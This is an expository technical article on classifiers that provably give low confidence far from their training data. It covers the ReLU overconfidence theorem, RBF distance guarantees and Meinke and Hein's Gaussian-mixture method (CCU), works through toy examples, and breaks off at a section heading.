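# Provably low confidence far from the training data: classifiers combined with density models

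## What it means to guarantee low confidence far from the data

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "dog" or "horse" for a photograph. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples and give a probability for every class along with the answer. These probabilities always add up to 100%, so a cat-dog-horse network shown a car or television static must still divide 100% among its three classes. Ordinary training does not prevent it from putting nearly all of that on "dog". Some classifiers come with a proof that this cannot happen far enough from the training data. As an input moves away from the data, the probabilities must even out until every class has the same share.

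The concern goes back to *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which evolved "fooling images" that networks classified with 99.99% confidence, although no person could recognize anything in them. Newer networks can be fooled too. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) started from a black canvas, changed under 4% of its pixels, and brought a vision transformer to a median confidence of 99.6% in chosen classes.

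### From scores to confidence

A network's last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ for an input $x$ into probabilities:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{\exp f_k(x)}{\exp f_1(x)+\exp f_2(x)+\dots+\exp f_K(x)}$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and horse are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The *confidence* of the classifier at this input is the largest of these probabilities, 66.5%. Confidence cannot fall below $1/K$, because $K$ numbers that sum to one cannot all be smaller than $1/K$. With three classes the minimum is 33.3%, and the classifier reaches it only when all three logits are equal.

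Confidence depends only on the differences between logits, through their exponentials. Tripling logits of 2, 1 and 0 to 6, 3 and 0 raises confidence to 95.0%, and multiplying the original logits by ten raises it to 99.995%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, pointed to this growth as the reason networks so rarely give an even split on unfamiliar inputs. It also underlies a theorem, discussed in the next section, that most standard networks approach certainty as an input moves off to infinity. Confidence is therefore the output of a formula and need not match how often the classifier is right.

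### Two sources of inputs

The *in-distribution* is the source of the inputs that the classifier learned to label. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input comes from anywhere else. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detecting such inputs, gives the example of a car photograph shown to an animal classifier. According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, some researchers reserve the term for inputs from classes absent from training, while others also include changes of style or setting. A pencil drawing of a dog would be OOD only in the wider sense. The distinction matters here because splitting confidence evenly over the classes is sensible for the car, which belongs to none of them, but not for the drawing, which still shows a dog.

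Reasoning mathematically about OOD inputs requires a description of where they come from. The *out-distribution* is a source of unrelated inputs. In practice, researchers approximate it with a large separate sample, such as millions of assorted images from the web.

A *density model* gives each point a probability density, which is high where the model's training data are common and low where they are rare. The simplest way to use one is to fit it to in-distribution data and treat low density as a warning. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (2022) calls this the natural strategy but reports its best-known failure, which is that deep generative models sometimes give higher density to unrelated images than to images like those they were trained on. Fitting a second density model to the out-distribution makes it possible to compute the *density ratio*, which is the in-distribution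 density at an input divided by the out-distribution density there. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show that if both densities were exactly right, a threshold on this ratio would catch the largest share of OOD inputs that any score could catch at a given rate of false alarms.

The density model that matters most for proofs is the *Gaussian mixture model* (GMM), a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps. In one dimension, with weights $a_j$ that sum to one, centres $\mu_j$ and widths $\sigma_j$, it is

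$$p(x)=\sum_j a_j\,\frac{1}{\sigma_j\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(x-\mu_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}\right)$$

As a one-dimensional example, the in-distribution model could be an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 and 4. Its density is 0.200 at $x=0$, 0.054 at $x=2$, and about $3\times10^{-9}$ at $x=10$. The out-distribution model could be a single Gaussian with standard deviation 4, centred at 2, with densities 0.088, 0.100 and 0.013 at the same points. The ratio of the in-distribution density to the out-distribution density is then 2.3 at 0, 0.54 at 2, and about $2\times10^{-7}$ at 10. Both densities shrink as $x$ moves away from the data, but the density of the narrow Gaussians shrinks far faster. *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) uses Gaussian mixture models (GMMs), even though they describe images crudely,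 because their behaviour far from the data can be calculated.

### Four claims about one toy classifier

People use "low confidence far from the data" for at least four different claims, which a small example helps distinguish. The inputs are points in the plane, there are three classes, and the training data are clustered around a centre. An ordinary network divides the plane among the classes and has nearly 100% confidence everywhere except on the thin borders between them. The plain network in Meinke and Hein's two-dimensional illustration looks much like this. The in-distribution and out-distribution models are both Gaussians at the centre of the data, with widths 1 and 3 respectively.

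The toy classifier blends the network's probabilities with a uniform guess:

$$p(y\mid x)=w(x)\,p_{\text{net}}(y\mid x)+\bigl(1-w(x)\bigr)\tfrac13,\qquad w=\frac{p_{\text{in}}}{p_{\text{in}}+p_{\text{out}}}$$

This is similar to but simpler than Meinke and Hein's certified certain uncertainty (CCU). At distance $\rho$ from the centre, the density ratio is $9e^{-4\rho^2/9}$, and away from the borders the confidence is $\tfrac13+\tfrac23w$.

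| Distance from centre | Density ratio | Weight $w$ on the network | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 0.90 | 93.3% |
| 1 | 5.8 | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 73.6% |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 42.8% |
| 4 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 33.8% |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 33.3% |

**Low confidence on average.** If 90 of 100 OOD test points lie 5 units out and the other 10 lie 1 unit out, the mean confidence is 39%. That seems close to the floor, but the classifier is over 90% confident on each of the 10 nearer points. Researchers more often report the *AUC*, the probability that a random in-distribution input gets a higher confidence than a random OOD input. An AUC of 50% is chance, and 100% is perfect separation. But AUC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a classifier that gives 99.9% confidence to every in-distribution input and 99% to every OOD input has an AUC of 100%. In practice,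 Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had an AUC of 90% against random noise even though its mean confidence on that noise was 91%.

Testing shows a classifier's confidence only on the inputs in the test set. Meinke and Hein took a network trained by *outlier exposure* (OE), which teaches a classifier to give uniform predictions on a large sample of unrelated images. The network's AUC for separating images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, from noise images was 98.8%. When they searched a region around each noise image for the input with the highest confidence, the AUC dropped to 0.0%.

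**An asymptotic guarantee** describes the limit of a classifier's confidence as an input moves off to infinity. The toy classifier has one because $w$ goes to zero, so confidence goes to one third. But the guarantee doesn't specify how far away an input must be for confidence to be low, which is a large omission. Changing the width of the out-distribution Gaussian from 3 to 1.01 leaves the limit the same, but the distance at which confidence falls to 34% increases from 3.9 units to 21.6. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) proved an asymptotic guarantee for their classifier ProoD in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*. Under a mild condition, ProoD's confidence tends to $1/K$ as an input is multiplied by an ever larger number.

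A **distance guarantee** gives a specific distance beyond which confidence stays below a given value. For the toy classifier, confidence is below 34% at every point more than 4 units from the centre. This covers an unlimited region, including points nobody will ever test, and anyone can check whether a new input lies in it by measuring its distance from the centre. Meinke and Hein proved such a guarantee for CCU, with the distance measured to the nearest training point and the threshold computed from the centres, widths and weights of the Gaussians. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, had already given one for radial basis function networks, an older design whose logits are sums of Gaussian bumps. A distance guarantee for every value above $1/K$ implies the asymptotic guarantee. The converse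 fails because knowing that a limit exists is not enough to determine how fast confidence approaches it.

**A ball certificate** is a proved upper limit on confidence over all inputs within a given radius of one particular input. In the toy, confidence is 42.8% at a point 3 units from the centre. A disc of radius 0.5 around that point comes no closer than 2.5 units to the centre, so confidence is at most 57.3% throughout the disc. For a disc of radius 1, the limit rises to 73.6%. A ball certificate can give a limit inside the 4-unit circle, where the distance guarantee gives none, but each disc needs its own computation.

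In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) gave a CIFAR-10 classifier a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of its ten classes. They allowed every pixel value to change by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hardly visible. Their classifier's confidence provably stays below 22.7% on every image in that range, where a uniform guess would be 10%. A network trained by outlier exposure had low confidence on the original photograph but was overconfident on an altered version from the same range.

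ProoD has an asymptotic guarantee, while CCU has a distance guarantee. Both also have ball certificates, but of different shapes. A reader who sees "provably low confidence" in a summary of either method can easily mistake which of these results is meant.

### What low confidence is good for

A classifier whose confidence drops when it should can decline to answer. The usual rule, as described in *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025), is to accept the top class if its probability reaches a threshold $t$ and reject the input otherwise. Hein and colleagues mention that a doctor could then check the diagnosis, or a car could turn to its other sensors. Meinke and colleagues add that the system could fall back to a "safe state".

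Raising the threshold makes the classifier reject more legitimate inputs. With $t=50\%$ the toy classifier abstains beyond 2.7 units, so if the in-distribution is the Gaussian of width 1, it rejects about 2.5% of legitimate inputs. With $t=90\%$ it rejects 59% of them.

A low confidence value also doesn't show why confidence is low. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish novelty rejection, where the input is unlike anything in the training set, from ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot recover the right answer, for instance because the classes overlap. The toy classifier gives 33.3% far from the data, but it would also give 33.3% at a point near the centre where the borders of all three classes meet and the network itself gives each class equal probability. The difference may not matter much for deciding whether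 to call a doctor.

Distance from the training data is not always a good reason to abstain. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes a case with a periodic function, where knowing the period determines the value at many points outside the training region. Those points were farther from the training data on average than the points whose values remained undetermined (1.16 against 0.82), so a rule that abstains by distance would have tended to abstain on the points that could be answered.

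Blending with a uniform guess does not change the order in which the classifier ranks the classes, because it multiplies every class's probability by the same positive number and adds the same constant. With the weight $w$ set to 0.1, the earlier cat, dog and horse probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% become 36.7%, 32.4% and 30.9%, and "cat" still comes first. Meinke and Hein point out that accuracy therefore does not suffer even if the density models are badly wrong about an input. Such errors do affect the confidence, and any decision that depends on a confidence threshold.

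### Which inputs count as far

A guarantee of low confidence far from the data is useful only to the extent that it covers inputs the classifier can receive. Suppose the toy classifier's inputs can only come from a square that runs from −2 to 2 in both directions. Its corners are 2.83 units from the centre, and confidence there is still 47%. The guarantee of less than 34% confidence beyond 4 units still holds, but no possible input is that far away.

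Images are in a similar position, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues noted that images therefore lie in a bounded box, so a theorem about inputs going to infinity does not directly apply to them. Whether a distance guarantee covers any images at all depends on how large its threshold is compared with the box and on how distance is measured. Meinke and Hein consider the ordinary straight-line distance between two images a poor measure, so they rescale each direction by how much the training data vary along it. An image that is close to the training data by one measure can be far from it by the other.

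Bitterwolf and colleagues, two of whom had built CCU, wrote a year later that it cannot give meaningful guarantees around points that resemble the in-distribution data or lie close to it. Meinke and colleagues repeated the point in 2021 and blamed the Gaussian mixtures, which are too weak a model for complex images. Low confidence on noise is easy to certify, but few people worry about a classifier receiving pure noise. A network with classes for cats, dogs and horses is much more likely to be shown a chimpanzee, which is far from the training data in meaning but not necessarily in any distance used in a theorem.

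## How standard networks behave far from their training data

Classifiers need a special design to guarantee low confidence far from their training data, because the most common kind of network becomes highly confident there. This kind is built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), functions that keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network becomes almost certain of one class along nearly every straight path leading away from the origin.

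### Why one class wins

A ReLU network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants called biases, and applies a ReLU to every result. The last layer leaves out the ReLU and outputs the logits.

For a given input, each hidden unit is either on (its value is positive and passes through unchanged) or off (the ReLU sets it to zero). Among inputs with the same on-off pattern, each ReLU always multiplies by one or always by zero, so the whole network is a single affine function, $f(x)=Vx+a$, where the matrix $V$ has one row per class. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ patterns, so it divides the input space into finitely many regions, with one affine function on each. The regions have flat sides and are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it.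 Convolutions, skip connections and pooling layers preserve this structure.

Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing number $t$ moves it outward along a ray. Each region is convex, so it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The ray therefore cannot leave a region and come back later. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

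In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $t\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$ and the angle brackets stand for the dot product. Each logit is a straight line in $t$. The class with the steepest line, $k^*$, overtakes all the others, and its lead grows without limit. Its probability is

$$p_{k^*}(tx)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k^*}\exp\bigl(-t\,\langle v_{k^*}-v_l,\,x\rangle+a_l-a_{k^*}\bigr)}$$

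As $t$ grows, every exponential in the sum shrinks to zero, so the probability tends to 1.

The argument works only if one line is steepest. If two rows of $V$ are identical, the lines of those two classes are parallel and the ratio of their softmax probabilities stays constant. Hein and colleagues therefore assume that $V$ has no two identical rows in any region. Ties are still possible, but only for inputs on certain planes with zero volume, so the theorem covers "almost any" input.

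A small example illustrates the theorem. The network has one input $x$, two classes A and B, and two hidden units, $h_1=\max(0,x)$ and $h_2=\max(0,x-2)$. The logits are $f_A=h_1+h_2$ and $f_B=h_1+1$. Above $x=2$ both units are on, so the logits are $2x-2$ and $x+1$, and $f_A-f_B=x-3$. The network therefore switches from B to A at $x=3$ and becomes more confident in A as $x$ increases further.

| Input $x$ | Logit of A | Logit of B | Confidence | Confidence with logits divided by 10 |
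|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 1 | 73.1% (B) | 52.5% (B) |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 73.1% (B) | 52.5% (B) |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 73.1% (A) | 52.5% (A) |
| 10 | 18 | 11 | 99.9% (A) | 66.8% (A) |
| 50 | 98 | 51 | over 99.99% (A) | 99.1% (A) |
| 100 | 198 | 101 | over 99.99% (A) | 99.99% (A) |

When $x$ is negative, both units are off, so both rows of $V$ are zero and therefore identical. Confidence stays at 73.1% no matter how far $x$ goes in that direction. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine identical rows in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway. Enforcing identical rows during training would be one way to avoid the overconfidence, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how to do this.

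Temperature scaling doesn't help, as the last column of the table shows. This common correction divides all logits by a fixed number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. With $T=10$, class A's lead grows a tenth as fast, so confidence reaches 99.9% at about $x=72$ instead of $x=9.9$, but it still approaches 100%. With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't even change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence, so the input at 100 still gets higher confidence than the one at 4. Rejecting inputs below a confidence threshold also fails, because an input far enough out will pass any threshold below 100%.

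### Other networks and other directions

The theorem does not say how far from the data the straight-line behaviour starts, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give some idea in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. They trained ReLU networks to predict numbers, followed the predictions outward from the training range, and fitted straight lines to them. The lines explained more than 99% of the variation in every case, so the predictions became close to linear almost as soon as the inputs left the training range. For infinitely wide networks with two layers, they also proved that the slope approaches its final value at a rate of $1/t$. Confidence may still be well below 100% just outside the data, because if two logits have similar slopes, it can take a long distance for one to build up a large lead over the other.

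Many newer networks, including most transformers behind language models, use GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. The theorem does not cover these networks because they have no exactly affine regions. *Exactness at Inference* trained 15 small GELU networks to reproduce a parabola. The outputs of 14 grew without limit in both directions. The other network had only positive input weights after training, and its output levelled off on one side, much like the two-class example to the left of zero. These networks predicted numbers, not classes, but logits that grew apart in the same way would drive a softmax to certainty. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) reports that one layer normalization, which rescales a layer's numbers to a standard size, is enough to keep predictions from growing without limit outside the training range.

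Averaging the predictions of several networks can reduce overconfidence far from the training data, but doesn't reliably remove it. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved that under mild conditions the uncertainty of an ensemble of ReLU networks approaches a fixed value as one input feature grows. Suppose three of five networks assign almost 100% probability to "cat" and the other two assign almost 100% to "dog". The average is then about 60% cat, and it stays there as the input moves farther away. This value depends on how the networks happen to disagree, and nothing pushes it towards an even split.

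### The first explicit distance

The distance guarantee that Hein and colleagues proved for radial basis function (RBF) networks appeared in the same paper as the ReLU theorem. The Gaussian bumps in such a network are centred on the training points $x_1,\dots,x_N$, and the logit of class $k$ is

$$f_k(x)=\sum_{l=1}^N \alpha_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}$$

A larger $\gamma$ makes the bumps narrower. The coefficients $\alpha_{kl}$ determine how much each training point adds to the logit of each class. Let $\alpha$ be the largest total difference between the coefficients of any two classes, that is, the maximum of $\sum_l|\alpha_{rl}-\alpha_{kl}|$ over all pairs of classes $r$ and $k$. Let $r_{\min}$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training point. If

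$$r_{\min}^2\ \ge\ \frac1\gamma\,\log\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\log(1+K\varepsilon)}\right)$$

then every class probability at $x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$.

The proof uses the fact that no training point is closer to $x$ than $r_{\min}$. No bump is therefore higher than $e^{-\gamma r_{\min}^2}$ at $x$, and two logits can differ by at most $\alpha e^{-\gamma r_{\min}^2}$. The condition on $r_{\min}$ ensures that this is at most $\log(1+K\varepsilon)$, so the exponentials of any two logits differ by a factor of at most $1+K\varepsilon$. The largest class probability is therefore at most $(1+K\varepsilon)/K = 1/K+\varepsilon$. The lower limit follows in the same way.

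For example, take $\gamma=1$, $\alpha=1000$, ten classes and $\varepsilon=0.01$. The inner logarithm is $\log 1.1=0.0953$, and 1000 divided by that is about 10,490, whose logarithm is 9.26. The square root of 9.26 is 3.04. Confidence is therefore at most 11% at every point more than 3.04 from all the training data. (Here $\varepsilon$ is an absolute margin, so 0.01 means one percentage point above the floor of 10%.)

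The distance barely depends on the coefficients. Raising $\alpha$ a thousandfold, to a million, only increases it to 4.02. The width of the bumps matters much more, and widening them by lowering $\gamma$ to 0.01 multiplies the distance by ten. Narrow bumps give a short distance, but they also lower confidence on any legitimate input more than a few units from its nearest training example. Hein and colleagues called proving something similar for a class of neural networks a very important open problem.

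### Images never reach infinity

Neither theorem necessarily affects image classifiers, because an image with $d$ pixel values stays inside the bounded box $[0,1]^d$. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so the opposite corners of its box are $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$ apart. With $\gamma=0.001$ and the other numbers as before, the RBF guarantee would begin at a distance of 96, where there are no images. With $\gamma=1$ it would begin at 3.04, far less than the box's diagonal.

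The ReLU theorem does not apply inside the box, because multiplying an image by a large number makes it invalid. For random noise, even a factor of 1.01 is nearly always too much, because at least one of the thousands of values is already close to 1. Hein and colleagues still tried the construction on 10,000 images of uniform noise. They found the smallest factor that brought each image to 99.9% confidence, then clipped every value above 1 back to 1 to make the images valid again. They also measured confidence on ordinary test images and on smoothed noise, and searched for the input with the highest confidence around each smoothed noise image, changing values by up to 0.3. The datasets are CIFAR-10, the 100-class CIFAR-100, handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographed house numbers (SVHN).

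| Training data | Mean confidence, test images | Mean confidence, noise | Mean confidence after search | Median factor for 99.9% | Clipped images above 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100% | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100% | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100% | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100% | 9.9 | 99.8% |

Clipping hardly helped. At the median factor for CIFAR-10, 8.1, every value above 0.12 ends up at 1, so a typical clipped image is mostly white with scattered specks. The network was still almost certain about it. (Networks trained to have low confidence around noise, by a method called adversarial confidence enhancing training or ACET, mostly needed larger factors, but these too reached 99.9%.)

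So valid images on which the networks are unjustifiably confident exist, and are easy to find by searching for them. But the noise column shows that on unoptimized noise, all four networks were less confident than on real test images, by more than half for MNIST. Their confidence was still far above the minimum of 10%, or 1% for CIFAR-100.

### Drift towards a constant answer

That partial drop in confidence is common. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions usually move towards a constant as inputs diverge from the training data. The constant is close to the best answer a network could give without seeing the input. For an ordinary classifier, this is the share of each class among the training labels. With ten equally common classes, it is 10% for each, the same even split that the guarantees aim for. If the classes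 are unequal, the constant prediction can be quite confident. For example, if 70% of the training photographs show dogs, it gives a 70% probability of dog.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text, and tested them on shifted data. For example, they tested CIFAR-10 networks on photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise, ImageNet networks on sketches and artistic renditions of the same objects, and a network for Amazon reviews on reviews by different users. To measure the size of each shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell the test data from the training data. The score was the average probability this classifier assigned to the right answer, ranging from 0.5 if it could not tell the two apart to 1 if it separated them perfectly. As the score rose, the original network's predictions tended to get closer to the constant. This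 pattern appeared with three training objectives and five training runs per setting.

They also used the drift to make a network abstain on unfamiliar inputs. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each possible action, which was 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for a blind guess is $0.1\times1-0.9\times4=-3.5$, so a network that falls back on the constant answer will abstain. The network abstained more often as the CIFAR-10 test images became noisier, although it had never seen a noisy image in training.

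After training, each weight matrix strongly amplifies a few directions, and the features of familiar inputs mostly point along them. The features of unfamiliar inputs point partly elsewhere, so they shrink from layer to layer until the biases, which are the same for every input, dominate the logits. Kang and colleagues measured this shrinkage in networks with and without normalization layers. They also found that when the features vanish, the remaining output is close to the constant answer.

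This is consistent with the ReLU theorem because the two results concern different changes to the input. The theorem applies to inputs that grow without limit in a fixed direction, whereas in the experiments the input changes direction and its size stays within the usual range, roughly as when a photograph of a car becomes a sketch. A single network can behave both ways. The main theoretical analysis by Kang and colleagues assumes inputs of length at most 1 and a ReLU network without biases. In such a network, multiplying the input by 100 multiplies every logit by 100. If an unfamiliar input of length 1 produces a gap of 0.1 between the logits of two classes, the confidence is 52.5%. Making that input 100 times longer raises the gap to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%.

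*Exactness at Inference* likewise concludes that both results are correct in their own settings. It attributes the drift partly to normalization and high-dimensional inputs, and partly to the softmax, whose outputs are bounded. The last reason is weak for confidence, because the softmax only caps confidence at 100%, the value it approaches under the ReLU theorem.

The drift is a tendency with known exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered digits to mislead a network, its features grew and its predictions moved away from the constant. A network that estimated age from photographs of faces drifted as expected when the images were blurry, but speckled noise made it predict higher and higher ages, possibly because it had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles. Nobody can yet fully explain when the drift occurs. It makes standard image classifiers less alarming than the ReLU theorem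 suggests, at least on inputs that weren't chosen to fool them, but it does not guarantee low confidence far from the training data.

### An input with no upper limit

Many classifiers take inputs with no fixed maximum, such as an income, a laboratory value or a date. Ulmer and Cinà showed that confidence also tends to 100% when only one such input grows and the others stay the same. Their result assumes that, in the region where the input vector ends up, $V$ has no zero entries and no two classes have the same coefficient for the growing input.

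Overconfidence can appear at quite ordinary values. In *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024) multiplied single variables in five datasets. For two sets of intensive-care records and one on diabetic eye disease, they used factors of 10, 100 and 1,000. A misplaced decimal point can produce a factor of 10. For datasets on beans and wines they used only 2, 3 and 4, because overconfidence already appeared there. They also proved that if the last layer is linear and confidence tends to 100% in this way, at least one of the numbers in the layer before it, called features, must grow without limit. Unusually large features are therefore a warning sign, and adding a penalty for them greatly improved the detection of the altered records. The penalty would not help with the unfamiliar images studied by Kang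 and colleagues, whose features tend to be small.

*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) uses networks that assign a patient to one of three stages (normal, mildly impaired or Alzheimer's disease) based on a brain scan and its date. The scan's features stay in a familiar range, but the date increases without bound. Hoffmann and Klein derive from the ReLU theorem that confidence must then tend to 100%. The condition they carry over, that no two rows of $V$ are identical, is slightly too weak to guarantee this. For example, a network with logits $f_A=m$ and $f_B=0$, where $m$ is a measurement from the scan, meets the condition, but its confidence does not depend on the date. Ulmer and Cinà's condition excludes this case.

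Hoffmann and Klein acknowledge that infinite time never occurs, but say that predictions already reach the limit over realistic periods, for example a few years away from the patient's known records. This can be checked using the expected calibration error they report, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. Mean confidence can therefore be no higher than accuracy plus this error.

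In a simulation with ten disease scores, the networks learned from about 14 months of data and then made predictions up to four and a half years outside that window. Accuracy fell from 78% to 14%, and the standard version had a calibration error of 0.64, so its mean confidence was at most 78% (0.14 + 0.64). At the limit of 100% confidence, the calibration error would have been 0.86. One plotted trajectory has nearly all its probability on a single score far from the data, so some predictions may approach that limit within a few years, but the average prediction does not.

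The real data cannot show how the networks behave a few years after training, because Hoffmann and Klein left out the study phase between the training scans (2005 to 2008) and the later test scans (2016 to 2025). On the last group, 11 scans from 2023 onwards, a plain network without access to the patient's history had a calibration error of 0.55. Its macro-F1 of 5.56% is only possible if it classified exactly one of the 11 scans correctly, so its mean confidence was at most 64%. That is too high for a network that was wrong on ten of 11 scans, but it is far from certainty, even some 15 years after training. Most of the calibration error came from the network's low accuracy. A version that also used the patient's earlier scans and diagnoses had a calibration error of 0.28, and treating its last layer's weights as uncertain reduced this to 0.18, though with only 11 patients these differences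 are rough.

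## Certified certain uncertainty: a classifier with two Gaussian mixtures

The architecture of ReLU networks makes them overconfident far from the data, so Meinke and Hein changed the classifier's architecture. Certified certain uncertainty (CCU) keeps an ordinary network and adds two Gaussian mixture models, one fitted to the in-distribution and one to the out-distribution. The ratio of their densities at an input determines how much weight the network's output gets there.

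### The formula

Suppose that every input comes from either the in-distribution or the out-distribution. The probability of class $y$ is then a weighted average over the two cases:

$$p(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x,\text{in})\,p(\text{in}\mid x)+p(y\mid x,\text{out})\,p(\text{out}\mid x)$$

The network's softmax output gives $p(y\mid x,\text{in})$, written $p_{\text{net}}(y\mid x)$ below. The term $p(y\mid x,\text{out})$ is the probability of a class, such as "dog", for an input unrelated to any of the classes. Meinke and Hein set it to $1/K$ for every class, since such an input gives no reason to prefer one class over another.

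Bayes' rule gives the two remaining terms. Let $\lambda=p(\text{out})/p(\text{in})$ be the prior odds, meaning how many unrelated inputs one expects for each legitimate one, and let $q(x)=p(x\mid\text{in})/p(x\mid\text{out})$ be the density ratio. Then $p(\text{in}\mid x)=q/(q+\lambda)$, and substituting this gives the CCU classifier:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{q(x)\,p_{\text{net}}(y\mid x)+\lambda/K}{q(x)+\lambda}$$

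The toy classifier in the first section was the case $\lambda=1$ with a single Gaussian in each mixture. The table shows the combined classifier's confidence for ten classes when the network alone assigns 100% confidence to one class.

| Density ratio | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.9% | 99.1% | 91.8% |
| 1 | 91.8% | 55.0% | 18.2% |
| 0.01 | 18.2% | 10.9% | 10.1% |

Only $q/\lambda$ matters, so $q=100$ with $\lambda=10$ gives the same confidence as $q=1$ with $\lambda=0.1$. With $\lambda=1$, an input that fits both sources equally well still gets 55% confidence, halfway between certainty and a uniform guess. Meinke and Hein say that $\lambda$ should in principle reflect how harmful an overconfident prediction would be, but they use 1 throughout, which amounts to assuming that half of all inputs are unrelated to the task. Meinke and colleagues called the same assumption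 "highly conservative" in their later work on ProoD.

As in the toy classifier, blending with a uniform guess cannot change which class is most probable. Very far from the data, a computer may round all $K$ probabilities to the same number, but the label can still be taken directly from the network's output. Accuracy can change, however, because the network trains together with the densities and may end up with different weights. On CIFAR-100, CCU's test error was 25.9%, compared with 23.3% for a plain network. On the other four datasets, the difference was at most 0.2 percentage points.

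### Why the out-distribution Gaussians must be wider

Take one Gaussian for each source, both with the same centre in $d$ dimensions. The in-distribution Gaussian has width $\sigma$ and the out-distribution Gaussian has width $\theta$. At distance $\rho$ from the centre, the density ratio is

$$q=\left(\frac{\theta}{\sigma}\right)^{d}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\rho^2}{2}\left(\frac1{\sigma^2}-\frac1{\theta^2}\right)\right)$$

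If $\theta$ is greater than $\sigma$, the inner bracket is positive and the exponential shrinks to zero as $\rho$ grows. The factor in front can be enormous for images, but it is constant, so the product also tends to zero. Moving the two centres apart adds terms to the exponent that grow only in proportion to $\rho$, so the $\rho^2$ term still dominates for large $\rho$.

The same reasoning works for mixtures. Far from all the centres, the in-distribution density falls at least as fast as its widest Gaussian. A single wider Gaussian in the out-distribution mixture would be enough to send the ratio to zero. Meinke and Hein make the stronger assumption that every out-distribution Gaussian is wider than every in-distribution one.

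This argument holds for any network. The network enters the formula only through $p_{\text{net}}$, which cannot exceed 1, so confidence is at most $(q+\lambda/K)/(q+\lambda)$. As $q$ goes to zero, this bound goes to $1/K$, even for a ReLU network whose own confidence approaches 100%. Meinke and Hein turn the argument into an explicit distance, which the next section derives.

Swapping the widths of the two Gaussians gives the opposite result. In the table below, both Gaussians are one-dimensional and centred at 0, the network's confidence is always 1, $K$ is 10 and $\lambda$ is 1.

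| Distance from centre | Ratio, σ = 1 and θ = 2 | Confidence | Ratio, σ = 2 and θ = 1 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 70.0% | 0.50 | 40.0% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 37.8% | 2.2 | 72.2% |
| 4 | 0.005 | 10.4% | 202 | 99.6% |
| 6 | 0.000003 | 10.0% | 365,000 | over 99.99% |

With the widths reversed, the classifier is least confident in the middle of its training data and approaches certainty as the input moves away. At a distance of 6, both densities are tiny, but the out-distribution density is much smaller, so the formula gives a probability close to 1 that the input is in-distribution.

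One bad component is enough to cause this, and tests on moderately distant inputs can miss it. Suppose the out-distribution Gaussian has width 2, and the in-distribution model puts 99% of its weight on a Gaussian of width 1 and 1% on a Gaussian of width 2.2. Confidence is then 11.8% at a distance of 6, 16.6% at 10, and 98.3% at 20.

### Why Gaussian mixtures

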